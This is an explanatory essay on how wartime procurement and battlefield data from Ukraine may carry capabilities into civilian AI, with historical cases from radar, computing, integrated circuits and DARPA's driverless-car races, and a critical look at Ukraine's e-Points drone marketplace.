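# How Wartime Procurement and Battlefield Data Carry Capabilities into Civilian AI

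## What it means for a capability to pass from war to civilian AI

In August 2026 the United Kingdom and Ukraine signed an agreement that lets British developers train AI models on recordings from the war in Ukraine. The UK government said in *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* that the deal could transform every part of public life, such as air traffic control and the railways, but would begin with defence and national security. A few days later, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) reported that Britain was considering the data for two military uses, decision support and target identification.

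People have long claimed that governments at war spend heavily, buy in a hurry and record in detail how their purchases perform, and that some of what results reaches civilians. For AI, the question is whether the products of war (recordings, trained software, cheaper parts, experienced engineers) reach civilian developers and help them, and whether civilians would have had the same things at about the same time without the war.

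### Buying, recording and steering

Procurement is the whole process by which a government acquires goods and services. US federal law (as published on govinfo) includes every stage, from working out what the government needs to closing the contract. A ministry that delivers improved drones sooner after a unit requests them has therefore changed its procurement, even if it spends no more money.

A battlefield data pipeline turns what sensors record in combat into trained software. In Ukraine, drones and other sensors feed their output into DELTA, the military's system for sharing battlefield information. Annotators mark and name the objects in individual video frames. Developers train models on these annotated frames, the models go to the front, and new footage joins the collection. Avengers Labs, the platform that the British agreement opens up, holds 5 million annotated frames, most of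 them from DELTA, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*.

The pipeline produces perception software, which interprets sensor data, and control software, which steers a machine accordingly. Perception software can, for instance, search live drone video for vehicles. In one use of control software that the ministry describes, an operator picks a target and the drone corrects its own path for the last part of the flight. The two kinds of software can have quite different civilian prospects. A model that recognises artillery has almost no civilian customers, but software that holds a small aircraft on course towards a chosen point might suit a company that inspects power lines.

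### How a detector learns, and what its weights are

Much of this perception software consists of object detectors. Given an image, a detector returns a set of boxes, each with a class label such as "tank" or "truck".

Training a detector starts with people labeling images by hand. For *A2A-UAV* (2026), a collection of images for detecting drones from the air, annotators drew a tight box around the visible parts of each aircraft, including the propellers. The team then checked every box by hand and corrected missing, duplicate and inaccurate ones. It kept 1,049 images with no box, because a drone could leave one camera's view while staying in another's. This work takes time, so 5 million annotated frames are worth far more to a developer than 5 million raw ones.

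The training program then runs the detector on each image and compares its output with the human answer. *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026), a paper on training drone detectors without pooling everyone's pictures, describes the usual score, which combines two kinds of error. In its simplest form:

L = L_loc + L_cls

L_loc is the error in the position and size of the box, and L_cls is the error in naming what is inside it. One common measure of position is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose an annotator drew a box 40 pixels wide and 20 high, and the detector returned a box of the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 600 pixels and together cover 1,000, so the score is 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. The program slightly adjusts the detector's internal numbers to lower L, and repeats this many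 times across the whole collection.

Those internal numbers are the weights, which the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) describes as the numerical values that a model has learned in training and that determine its output. Weights can be copied as a file without the pictures that produced them, so a rule against copying the data does not by itself settle who may have the weights. Another developer can also start from them instead of training a model from scratch. In *MatchPlant* (2025), an open-source system for finding individual maize plants in drone pictures, the developers started with weights trained on COCO, a public collection of labelled everyday photographs, and retrained the detector on young maize. Someone could in principle do the same with weights trained on battlefield data, but those weights would be worth using only if they were better for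 the job than the free civilian ones.

### Dual use, spin-off, spin-on and spillover

EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, an official summary of the European Union's rules, defines dual-use items as those, including software and technology, that can be used for both civil and military purposes. Exporters in the EU need authorisation for items on an official list, which includes electronics, computers, sensors and navigation equipment. The same quality that makes an item attractive to civilians can therefore also make it subject to export licensing.

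Writers on dual-use technology often treat something that could serve both military and civilian purposes as if it had already done so. *A Survey of Dual-Use Issues* (White, Bell and colleagues, 1996), a study for the Pentagon's research agency, found considerable inconsistency in how people used the term "dual use". It cited an earlier observation that a dual-use item may stay in military hands because of its cost, its performance or the regulations around it. For its statistics, *Dual use inventions* (Caviggioli, De Marco and colleagues, 2022) used a stricter definition, counting a military invention as dual use only if a later civil patent cited it. The broader meaning, that an item could serve both purposes, is more useful here because it leaves open whether a capability has actually passed into civilian use.

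A spin-off is a technology that the military developed and civilians later use. The standard example is the Global Positioning System (GPS), which *Dual Use Technology*, an encyclopedia entry, lists as a military system that drivers now use to navigate. A spin-on goes the other way, from civilian development to military use. White and colleagues give the example of the KC-10A Extender, a US Air Force aircraft that the manufacturer adapted from the DC-10 airliner.

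Spillover is a benefit from research or production that reaches people who did not pay for it. Caviggioli and colleagues point to an Amazon drone patent that cites earlier inventions by the arms makers Lockheed and Northrop Grumman. If Amazon's engineers learned something from those documents, they learned it for free. They may not have, since a survey of inventors cited in the same paper found that only about half of the links between patents reflected an actual flow of knowledge. A spin-off can happen with very little spillover, as when a defence company sells a military sensor to civilian buyers at a price that captures most of its value.

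### What can move

Seven kinds of thing can pass from a war to civilian AI:

- data, such as annotated frames that a civilian developer could train on directly;
- weights, which hold much of what a model learned from the data;
- cheaper components, where military orders are big enough to bring down the cost of making each camera, chip or motor;
- methods, such as a procedure for labelling pictures or a way of flying without satellite navigation;
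- people, who learn a trade in uniform or on a military contract and then change jobs;
- companies that start with a military customer and later find civilian ones;
- rules and habits of safety, such as test procedures and the routine reporting of accidents.

Historical evidence is much better for some of these than for others. *Crisis Innovation* (2022), Gross and Sampat's summary of their research on American science in the Second World War, describes what the US radar programme left to industry: technical knowledge, people and organisations with experience in a new field, manufacturing capacity, and a military that went on buying. Nothing in that list closely resembles trained weights or millions of labelled pictures. These are also easier to withhold, since a ministry can keep a dataset on its own servers but will find it harder to stop an engineer's experience from spreading.

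### Four premises

The claim that war advances civilian AI sounds like a single statement, but it needs four things to be true:

1. War produces something useful that civilians lack.
2. That thing can leave the military, legally and practically.
3. It works in civilian conditions.
4. Civilians would not have had it as soon without the war.

All four conditions have to hold for the same thing. A case can seem convincing when it uses the size of Ukraine's dataset to show that war produces something rare and a former army engineer's career to show that it leaves the military, but the engineer does not take the dataset along.

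The rarity claimed in premise 1 is easy to support. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine writes that private companies would find a comparable dataset virtually impossible to build, which is believable given what the frames show. The data's usefulness for civilian AI is less certain because its categories are tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and military drones. Civilian AI would probably benefit more from what the models learn incidentally, such as how ground and vehicles look in infrared from a moving aircraft.

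War tends to produce useful technology together with restrictions on its use. In 1940 the US Congress gave the Patent Office power to keep inventions secret. Gross and Sampat report that at the height of the war, secrecy orders covered more than half of the patents in fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic materials, and in some cases 90 percent. The orders kept sensitive technology out of public view, but they also blocked commercial use and held back later inventions that might have built on the secret ones. Today the restrictions may be technical. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that British firms will work inside a secure system from which they cannot download the underlying data.

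Premise 3 concerns domain shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. Domain shift usually lowers accuracy. Even without it, a detector that works well for an army can be a nuisance where targets are rarer. Engineers describe a detector by its detection rate, the share of real targets it finds, and its false alarm rate, the share of images without a target in which it reports one. Suppose a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% processes 100,000 images. If 10,000 of them contain a target, as might happen over a busy front, it finds 9,000 and raises 900 false alarms. If only 10 contain an intruder, as might happen along a quiet railway fence, it finds 9 and raises about 1,000 false alarms, and the guards soon stop checking its alarms.

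### Why timing is the hardest to show

Nobody can check premise 4 directly, because it compares what happened with what would have happened in the same years without the war. Anyone with access can check the other premises by reading a licence or running a detector on civilian pictures and counting its mistakes.

Tracing a path from a military invention to a civilian one does not show that the civilian inventors needed the military work. Caviggioli and colleagues studied 63,615 military patent families (groups of filings that cover the same invention) from 2002 to 2012 and found that later civil patents had cited 42% of them. This is decent evidence that military knowledge reaches civilian inventors, but they might have reached the same point from other sources a few months later. Schmid's *The Diffusion of Military Technology* (2017) tested the common view that military inventions spread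 poorly and found no significant difference between the rates at which military and civilian patents spread, after controlling for other influences. This finding supports the claim that military inventions pass into civilian use, but it also weakens the argument that war benefits civilian technology, because the same engineers might have done the public as much good in civilian laboratories.

The choice of examples also adds bias, because people remember the successes. Schmid notes that semiconductors and the Internet, which both drew on military funding, led to many later innovations, while stealth technology and light-water nuclear reactors did not.

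Gross and Sampat found that American regions with heavy wartime research had decades of faster growth in invention, along with new businesses and jobs. Their preliminary evidence suggests that the concentration of people and firms was self-reinforcing and did not depend on continued federal money, but they still consider the reason for such long-lived effects an open question. Some of a region's growth may also come from inventors who would otherwise have worked elsewhere, which limits what a comparison between regions can show.

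A more modest version of premise 4 is that war only made a capability available sooner. In AI, whether it did, and by how long, depends heavily on how quickly civilian developers can catch up. The maize researchers, for example, had free public weights to start from.

### Wartime urgency and peacetime military money

Many of the best-known examples in this debate, including GPS and the Internet, grew out of Cold War programmes that ran for years on steady defence budgets rather than out of wartime urgency. So did much of the American university research system, which Schmid, drawing on the economist David Mowery, describes as a lasting source of civilian inventions, new firms and trained scientists. Defence research spending is large even when a country is not mobilising for a major war. In 2015 the United States spent $73.5 billion on defence research and development (R&D), 52.4% of all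 federal R&D spending.

The Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran most American war research from the early 1940s, had to solve particular military problems fast and mostly used existing science. Gross and Sampat contrast this with peacetime policy, which pays for research that private companies are likely to underfund and can wait for the results. Patient funding might help civilians by training people and building basic knowledge, while urgent research might do more to build production capacity and move inventions from the laboratory to the factory. GPS is therefore good evidence of what long-term military budgets can do, but weak evidence of what the war in Ukraine will do for civilian AI.

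The Second World War is a better but imperfect match. In an earlier paper, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (2020), Gross and Sampat argue that parts of the wartime approach remain useful in a crisis, but caution against generalising too far from that war to other settings. The American programme drew on universities and factories that no enemy was bombing, whereas Ukraine is building its data pipeline under fire.

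## Earlier transfers in radar, computing and self-driving cars

In September 1940 a British mission led by the scientist Henry Tizard took the cavity magnetron, a closely guarded secret, to the United States because British industry was too busy with the war to exploit it fully. The magnetron sped up the American radar programme, and by the early 1950s airport controllers, weather forecasters and telephone companies were using equipment descended from that work.

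Radar, computing and self-driving cars come up in almost every argument about what civilians gain from military technology. The details relevant to the four premises are how each one moved from military to civilian use, how long that took, and whether civilians would have had it anyway.

### Radar

Several armed forces already had radar in 1940, but many of their sets used wavelengths of a metre or more and needed large antennas. The width of a radar dish's beam, in degrees, is roughly

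θ ≈ 70 λ / D

where λ is the wavelength and D is the diameter of the dish. An operator needs a narrow beam to tell one aircraft from another. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, a one-metre dish gives a beam about 7 degrees wide. At the 1.5 metres of early British airborne sets, the same beam would need a dish 15 metres across, far too big for an aircraft.

A committee under Alfred Loomis, a wealthy American with a private laboratory, looked for a microwave source and found none powerful enough, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre that took many of its first employees from the wartime programme. The British magnetron, a metal block with a ring of small cavities around a central space, solved the problem. A magnet bends the paths of electrons crossing that space, and as they sweep past the cavities they set off microwaves inside, much as moving air makes a whistle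 sound. The size of the cavities determines the frequency.

To build on it, the government's new research committee set up a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and named it the Radiation Laboratory to mislead outsiders. Work began in November 1940, months before the contract was ready. As Gross and Sampat recount, the laboratory grew from about 20 scientists to nearly 4,000 people. It designed more than 100 radar systems, including sets that found submarines from the air, a long-range navigation system called LORAN, and a radar for guiding pilots to land when they could not see the runway.

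The laboratory's scientists had planned to hand prototypes to manufacturers, but few companies knew how to make microwave parts. Manufacturers therefore sent engineers to MIT to learn each device, and laboratory staff went into the factories with the designs. Industry eventually built about $1.5 billion worth of radar to the laboratory's designs, roughly fourteen times the value of the laboratory's own contracts. When the war ended, the United States had a microwave industry and scientists who understood microwaves.

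The laboratory closed on the last day of 1945, and most of its staff went back to universities. Some of them first wrote up what they knew, and a commercial publisher released the results as the 28-volume Radiation Laboratory Series. The laboratory explained in the foreword that President Roosevelt had told every agency to record its wartime work, and that a bare chronology would have been little use to later researchers. Anyone could buy the books, including engineers who had never held a security clearance.

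Civilian uses of radar technology arrived at different speeds. In 1946 the US Civil Aeronautics Administration demonstrated a control tower with radar at Indianapolis, and by the early 1950s controllers at some major airports used radar routinely. Wartime operators had noticed that rain cluttered their screens, so the Weather Bureau took over surplus Navy sets soon after the war. It did not get a network radar designed for weather until 1959. AT&T opened a chain of microwave towers across the country in 1951 to carry telephone calls and television. Raytheon, which had mass-produced magnetrons, began selling a microwave oven about the size of a refrigerator in 1947. Compact ovens for home kitchens took another twenty years.

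Radar would have come without the war. Several countries developed it independently in the mid-1930s, although fear of war drove much of that work, and Soviet and Japanese engineers built cavity magnetrons before the British did. According to *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), a study of radar and atomic weapons, the United States lagged behind Britain and Germany between the wars partly because nobody directed its scattered research, and the wartime agencies gave the work a strong push.

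The armed forces bought more than $3 billion worth of radar by 1945, and no airline or weather service could have justified spending on that scale. Without those purchases, civilians would probably not have had cheap, well-understood microwave equipment by 1946. A delay of five or ten years seems plausible, but nobody can say exactly how long it would have been. Gross and Sampat caution that participants wrote much of the history, and that some of them had postwar policies to promote.

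### What the research contracts did for particular places

Radar was the largest programme of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which spent over $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Gross and Sampat used the patents from these contracts to test whether the spending changed where Americans invented things.

They divided American patents into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county, such as electronics in the county that includes MIT. They calculated the share of each cluster's wartime patents that came from OSRD contracts, then compared heavily funded clusters with the others year by year, from before the war into the postwar decades. If the money had gone to places that were already pulling ahead, the gap should already have been widening in the 1930s.

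The gap opened only after the war and lasted until at least the 1970s. Across the country, invention shifted towards the fields that OSRD had paid for.

This is the best statistical evidence that a wartime research programme had lasting civilian effects. It is stronger than the story of any single invention because it includes the contracts that led nowhere. Its weak point is how the money was distributed. The committee found many of its scientists through its members' personal networks, and ten states received 90% of the spending. Places with well-connected electronics researchers might have been about to grow in 1945 anyway, for reasons that earlier patents would not show, such as the arrival of television. Similar growth before the war makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

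### Computers, from firing tables to airline seats

In the Second World War the US Army needed firing tables, which told gunners how to aim at different ranges and in different conditions. A person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours to calculate one trajectory. In 1943 the Army hired the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC, an electronic machine that could do it in about 30 seconds. The engineers finished it too late for the war and unveiled it in February 1946.

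The ideas spread almost at once. In June 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann drafted a description of ENIAC's planned successor, a computer that would keep its program in the same memory as its data, and an Army officer on the project circulated the draft widely. The university taught a summer course on the subject in 1946. Maurice Wilkes came from Cambridge to attend, then returned and built a computer called EDSAC. The tea-shop company J. Lyons adapted its design and was running office work on its own machine by 1951. That same year the US Census Bureau received a computer from a company founded by ENIAC's two chief designers. Computers had moved from an Army contract to civilian offices in about eight years.

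Those designers also had a patent on ENIAC, but a federal judge struck it down in 1973, partly because von Neumann's draft had made the ideas public and partly because the judge found that they had drawn on earlier work by John Atanasoff, a physicist in Iowa. Electronic computing would probably have come without the Army, given Atanasoff's work and that of Konrad Zuse, who had a programmable machine running in Berlin in 1941, though it used relays instead of electronic tubes. The Army paid to build at full scale, and its lax control of the draft let anyone copy the design.

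After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the US Air Force wanted to combine reports from many radars and direct fighters towards incoming bombers. That required a computer that could respond within seconds and keep running all day. MIT was already building one, Whirlwind, which had started as a flight simulator for the Navy. It became the prototype for SAGE, the air defence system.

Whirlwind's memory tubes were slow and broke down often, so Jay Forrester, who led the project, replaced them in 1953 with magnetic cores. A core is a tiny ring of magnetic material that stores a 1 or a 0 according to the direction of its magnetism. The rings sit at the crossings of a grid of wires. To change one ring, the computer sends half the necessary current down one vertical wire and half along one horizontal wire, and only the ring where they cross receives enough to flip. A 32-by-32 grid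 can therefore address 1,024 rings with 64 wires. Nearly every large computer used core memory until chips replaced it in the 1970s.

IBM won the contract to build the SAGE computers, earning roughly $500 million from the work in the 1950s and learning to mass-produce core memory. Its engineers also spent years connecting distant operators to a central machine over telephone lines. IBM used that experience in SABRE, a booking system for American Airlines that gave agents in many cities immediate access to one record of every seat. The first SAGE centre opened in 1958, and SABRE was handling bookings across the airline's network by 1964. SABRE ran on IBM 7090 computers, which IBM had developed partly to fill an Air Force order for missile warning.

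An online booking system would almost certainly have appeared without SAGE, though it might well have taken until the late 1960s. American Airlines already knew that seats were hard to keep track of and had used electromechanical seat-counting machines since the 1940s. Outside MIT, An Wang at Harvard and Jan Rajchman at the electronics company RCA were also working on magnetic cores. The competing claims led to years of patent disputes, which for IBM ended with a $13 million payment to MIT in 1964. Without SAGE, however, IBM would have had to train its engineers at its own expense, for a customer that wanted one system.

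### Integrated circuits for missiles and the Moon

By the late 1950s military electronics contained so many transistors that the joints between them had become a common cause of failure. Guidance computers also had to be small and light enough for missiles to carry. The armed services paid for several ways of shrinking circuits. According to *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a paper on the government's role in microelectronics, the Navy spent about $5 million on a project called Tinkertoy, the Army spent $26 million on small stackable modules, and the Air Force backed an approach it called molecular electronics.

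None of these programmes produced the integrated circuit. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated a working circuit made entirely of semiconductor material in August 1958, without government funding, though he knew the government was interested. He built it by hand. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor saw how to manufacture such circuits using a process his company had already developed for transistors. The process formed every component in the flat surface of a silicon wafer under a protective layer of oxide, and Noyce proposed printing metal connections on top.

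The government's larger contribution was to buy early chips while they were expensive and not very good. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, a page on the first computers to use them, the chips were slow, did the work of only a handful of parts each, and cost many times as much as the transistors they replaced. IBM, the biggest private customer for semiconductors, decided against using chips in its new System/360 computers. In 1962 NASA chose them for the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft, and the Air Force soon did the same for its Minuteman II missile. These two programmes drove the chip market through 1964, according to the website History of Computer Communications.

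The economist John Tilton published the yearly figures in a 1971 book on the semiconductor industry. The government share covers equipment for defence, the space programme and a few other federal agencies.

| Year | Average price of an integrated circuit | Share of US output going to the government |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $50.00 | 100% |
| 1963 | $31.60 | 94% |
| 1964 | $18.50 | 85% |
| 1965 | $8.33 | 72% |
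| 1966 | $5.05 | 53% |
| 1967 | $3.32 | 43% |
| 1968 | $2.33 | 37% |

The price of integrated circuits fell by five-sixths in three years while the government was still buying most of the output. Military orders and the manufacturing experience they gave chipmakers explain only part of the drop, because chipmakers were also trying to win civilian customers. In the mid-1960s Fairchild priced some simple chips below what they cost to make to attract commercial buyers. Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965) listed one Fairchild chip at 99 cents when the average price was still above eight dollars.

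Texas Instruments and Fairchild owned their integrated circuit designs and could sell to anyone, so the technology did not have to be transferred out of the military. Within five years of the Apollo decision, civilian buyers were taking more than half the output. Civilian demand kept growing relative to that of the government, the first customer. Slomovic's figures for all semiconductors show government purchases falling from $258 million in 1960, or 48% of the total, to $201 million in 1973, or 6%.

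Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947 to improve telephone switching, with little influence from military demand, and Kilby developed his integrated circuit in a company laboratory. Computer makers wanted smaller parts for their own reasons. Without Apollo and Minuteman, chips would probably still have reached ordinary products, but some years later.

A later programme, begun in 1979, offers a rough comparison. The Pentagon paid companies to develop very fast chips for weapons because commercial firms had lost interest in its special requirements. Slomovic notes that companies outside the programme pursued similar chips on more relaxed schedules. By then a large civilian market was paying for progress in chips, and military money seems to have given the companies that took it a head start of little more than a few years.

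### Self-driving cars

In 2000 the US Congress set a goal that a third of the military's operational ground combat vehicles should run without crews by 2015. By 2002, more than a decade of military funding had produced only a few slow and clumsy prototypes, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, decided to offer a prize open to any team with an American leader.

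In March 2004, 15 driverless vehicles competed for a $1 million DARPA prize on a 142-mile desert route, and the best of them covered about 7 miles. DARPA doubled the prize and held the race again in October 2005 over 132 miles. Of the 23 vehicles that started, five finished, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Stanford University's entry, a Volkswagen called Stanley, won in just under seven hours.

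DARPA (2006) reported to Congress that the second race cost it about $7.8 million plus the prize. The teams and their sponsors paid for the vehicles, and more than 1,000 people on the semi-finalist teams gave much of their own time. Stanford's main backers were Volkswagen, Android, Red Bull and a venture capital firm. DARPA thus got a good deal of research that civilians paid for themselves.

Stanley's hardware was mostly ordinary. Its roof carried five laser range finders, a camera and a radar, and its boot held six computers with laptop-class processors. The Stanford team saw the race as a software competition because a commercial off-road car could handle the terrain if steered well. Their program combined the sensor readings into a map of drivable ground and used it to choose a direction and speed. DARPA required every team to submit a technical paper and published all of them.

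DARPA held another race in 2007, in a mock town with traffic. Researchers from the races then moved to Google, which started a self-driving car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team. He brought in colleagues from Stanford and Chris Urmson, a leader of the rival team from Carnegie Mellon University. The project became the company Waymo in 2016 and opened driverless rides to the general public in the Phoenix area in 2020, 15 years after Stanley's win. R&D World reports that robotaxis now operate in cities from San Francisco to Shanghai.

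A sensor also moved into civilian use. Team DAD, one of the 2005 entrants, had built a spinning unit with 64 lasers that could measure distances all around a moving vehicle. DARPA reported that the team was looking for military customers, but the company behind it, Velodyne, became a leading supplier to self-driving car developers, including Google.

The army did not get its driverless fleet. Even an army supply convoy has to cope with rough ground and hostile people, whereas a taxi company can choose a mapped city with good weather. DARPA (2014) listed the information technology and car industries first among those advancing the field, ahead of universities and the Defense Department.

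Researchers had made cars steer themselves long before the prize. In 1995 a team under Ernst Dickmanns in Munich drove a Mercedes to Denmark and back with the computer in control for most of the trip, and Carnegie Mellon researchers crossed the United States in a van that did nearly all its own steering. Neither project was purely civilian, since Dickmanns worked at a university of the German armed forces and the Carnegie Mellon work had received military funding. Better sensors and faster computers would have reached carmakers in any case. The contests probably saved some years because they showed that the problem was solvable and because Google's future engineers met through them.

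### Shared tests for speech recognition

DARPA's work on speech recognition had a less visible but wider effect on AI. In the 1970s it paid several groups to build systems that understood spoken sentences, then stopped, partly because the results were hard to interpret. When it resumed this work in the 1980s, its contractors had to train their systems on the same recordings and submit them to the same tests. A civilian government laboratory, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, scored the systems.

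The usual score is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate is the number of words the system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the speaker said. If the speaker says ten words and the system gets one wrong and misses another, the rate is 20%. Previously, each laboratory could choose its own speakers and vocabulary, so nobody could compare the laboratories' results.

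An early collection of speech recordings consisted of questions about naval ships, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Later ones used sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and telephone conversations between strangers. In 1992 DARPA helped fund the creation of the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, which distributes such collections to companies and universities. Researchers were still using the telephone recordings in 2016, when a Microsoft team reported an error rate of 5.9% on them, about the same as professional transcribers.

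Most benchmarks for AI models today follow the same pattern of public training data, a common test and a fixed way of scoring. Scientists in other fields had run comparisons before, and machine learning researchers would surely have adopted shared tests of some kind even without DARPA. But because DARPA funded the research, it could require common tests from university laboratories that otherwise had little reason to give up flattering private ones.

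### War or military patronage?

Only radar closely fits the claim about war. The threat determined the schedule, and the work went from basic research to mass production in under five years. ENIAC began as a war project but was not finished until the war had ended. SAGE was built to defend against a Soviet bomber attack that never came, although the Korean War made defence funding easier to get while the Air Force was planning it. Congress set its target for driverless vehicles before the attacks of September 2001, and losses to roadside bombs in Iraq later added urgency. The speech programme was not tied to any particular war.

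NASA is a civilian agency, but it bought integrated circuits for Apollo for much the same reason the Air Force bought them, because weight mattered more than price. Cold War rivalry drove both purchases, which makes it hard to separate military from civilian demand. The chip industry needed a rich customer with an unusual problem, and a government can be one in peacetime.

Military funders also missed useful approaches. The services backed three routes to smaller circuits and did not foresee the one that succeeded. A decade of contracts for driverless vehicles advanced the technology less than two races did. In both cases, the useful result came when officials bought or rewarded something that outsiders had built in their own way. Urgency might make that more common, because a commander who needs equipment next month cares less about whose idea it was. The radar programme put a foreign invention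 at the centre of its work within weeks, which supports this view, but it is only one case.

### What the successful transfers had in common

In every case someone released the knowledge. The radar scientists published after the war, von Neumann's draft circulated before anyone had thought much about patents, and DARPA's race rules required publication. The timing depended on secrecy. Microwave engineers outside the programme had to wait for peace, while the speech recordings contained nothing secret and could be released as soon as they were ready. Front-line footage is closer in secrecy to the radar reports than to recordings of people reading a newspaper aloud.

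Licences also helped civilian firms use inventions that others owned. Bell Labs began to license the transistor in 1952 for $25,000, and Texas Instruments, then a small company, was among the buyers. MIT collected money for core memory but did not stop computer makers from using it. Because the rights were cheap or at least available, civilian firms could start work without first winning a lawsuit.

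The things that spread were mostly parts and techniques that could go into many products, such as the magnetron, core memory, chips, laser sensors and the word error rate. Whole military systems were harder to transfer. No airline bought a SAGE centre, and even the landing radar had to fit in with civilian instruments and procedures that pilots already preferred. A trained detector of armoured vehicles is more like a whole system, so it will probably transfer less easily than the labelling procedure behind it.

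A civilian customer was also ready to pay, or soon would be. American Airlines had a booking problem before IBM could solve it, and telephone companies wanted more capacity. Google could afford to lose money on self-driving cars for more than a decade, which few carmakers would have been willing to do in 2009.

Some failures may have met these conditions too, but the chip industry at least shows what happens when they weaken. By the 1980s the military wanted chips that withstood radiation and extreme temperatures, came with elaborate proof of reliability, and stayed in production for as long as a weapon was in service. Commercial buyers needed none of this. Slomovic found that chipmakers were increasingly unwilling to take military work, and the Pentagon, once the industry's best customer, struggled to keep up with the technology it had helped launch.

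## How wartime buying speeds up development

Military orders supported the early chip industry, but military requirements later discouraged chipmakers from taking defense work. The way a government buys can affect technical progress as much as the amount it spends.

### Demand, feedback and volume

A manufacturer that expects steady orders can afford to buy moulds, hire engineers and try designs that may fail. Ukraine began buying drones through a pilot project in March 2023, and the government had to renew it every year. The Ministry of Defence said in *Government decision enhances the efficiency of drone procurement* that the yearly renewals left manufacturers uncertain and made planning harder, and it announced a permanent procedure. The Defence Procurement Agency, which buys for the ministry, has also begun paying effective drone makers in advance, according to the ministry's *Nearly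 half a million UAVs and other equipment delivered to the military* (2026). That money lets them order parts before they deliver.

Designers need feedback to learn which faults to fix. In peacetime, a company may wait months for the results of an army trial. Ukrainian manufacturers can check in real time how their drones rank against others, how many missions they have flown and which units use them most, according to the ministry's *Troops order the largest volume of UAVs, UGVs and EW systems*.

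Large orders spread the cost of tools and design over more units and give workers practice. Ukraine signed drone contracts worth about $8 billion between January and June 2026, twice as much as in the same months of 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *1.2 million weapons in a year* (2026).

A ministry that promises to buy one model for five years gives its manufacturer certainty but cannot easily switch when soldiers report that the model no longer works. Ukraine handles this trade-off by placing large central orders while letting combat units choose some of their equipment.

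### From a filmed strike to a delivered drone

Units earn part of that choice through e-Points. When a crew hits a target, the unit uploads video and photographs to the DELTA system. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to *Ukraine turns war into a video game*, a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. In one April 2026 case, the first video came from the attacking drone and the second from a surveillance drone that filmed the body. Officials verify the hit, then credit the unit with points. The videos can later serve as training data for AI models.

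The government keeps the point values secret, but Mykhailo Fedorov, now defence minister, wrote in 2025 that an infantryman was worth 12 points. Enemy drone pilots are worth twice as much. Units also earn points for reconnaissance, delivering supplies and evacuating the wounded.

The ministry describes the rest of the process in *How the military can obtain equipment through DOT-Chain Defence*. An authorised member of the unit logs in through DELTA to Brave1 Market, the online catalogue of the government's defence technology agency, and chooses products with the unit's points. The points determine what the state will buy for the unit and are never converted into money. The order then passes to DOT-Chain Defence, the procurement agency's system for deliveries and paperwork. The manufacturer arranges a handover directly with the unit, and both sign a digital delivery note. The supplier, the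 unit's commander and the procurement agency then sign an acceptance certificate, and the agency pays.

The updated scheme started on 1 August 2025. From January to April 2026, units ordered equipment worth 14 billion hryvnias (UAH) and received more than 181,000 items, according to the ministry's *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment* (2026). By June, orders since the launch had passed UAH 33 billion and included more than 500,000 drones, according to the ministry's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*. In November, *What do front-line units pick most* (Mukhina, 2026) put orders at over $2 billion. That figure may include purchases with units' own money, which the marketplace had begun to accept by the summer.

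Deliveries took 10 to 20 days in December 2025, according to UNN's *Amazon for war*, and about eight days by the following summer. The later figure covers only goods the manufacturer has in stock.

These numbers come from the government, and the marketplace they cover supplements normal supply. In October 2026, one in five drones the procurement agency bought went through DOT-Chain Defence, as Mukhina (2026) reported in *Fifteen months ago, Ukraine's online arms store for front-line units didn't exist*. That share includes orders units paid for from their budgets. Most of the volume still comes from central contracts, though the ministry uses performance data from the marketplace to decide what those contracts should require.

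The marketplace probably helps development most by giving manufacturers quick feedback. In September 2026 the Ukrainian magazine Компьютерное Обозрение reported that units were ordering more interceptors, drones that destroy other drones, than any other type (*Понад 590 тис БпЛА замовлено через Brave1 Market з початку року*). Monthly orders for fixed-wing attack drones peaked at six times their level at the start of the year. A manufacturer can see such a shift in its own orders within weeks.

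### Criticism of points for kills

The Washington Post's report compared e-Points to a first-person shooter video game. The moral objection is that the scheme treats a person's death as currency. The soldier in the April video threw his hands above his head and began to run. He may not have been surrendering, but the laws of war forbid attacking someone who clearly surrenders, and a drone pilot has seconds to judge. Rewarding the pilot's unit for a death gives it a reason to decide that a soldier is not surrendering.

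Scoring can also distort tactics. *Exchange of e-points for drones*, a collection of reports on the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET, includes a video of two pilots from the same unit racing each other to attack Russian soldiers. Top units also get the best hardware first, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine turned combat into currency*. This puts good equipment in skilled hands but may leave struggling units further behind.

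Supporters say army leaders set the point values to match their strategy. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads Brave1, told the Post that Russia had pulled its vehicles back and was relying on small groups of infantry, so officials doubled the points for hitting Russian soldiers in autumn 2025. In Forces News' *Inside military marketplace helping Ukraine replenish its frontline more quickly*, a Ukrainian soldier said pilots do not care about their scores.

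The last point is a weak defence. If pilots ignore their scores, the points mostly determine who gets equipment, but if the points change what pilots attack, as the ministry believes, the worry about incentives is justified. The ministry credits the higher point values with measurable improvements, and reported that Ukrainian forces killed or seriously wounded more than 35,300 Russian troops in March 2026. But Russia's own tactics also raised its losses, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the points.

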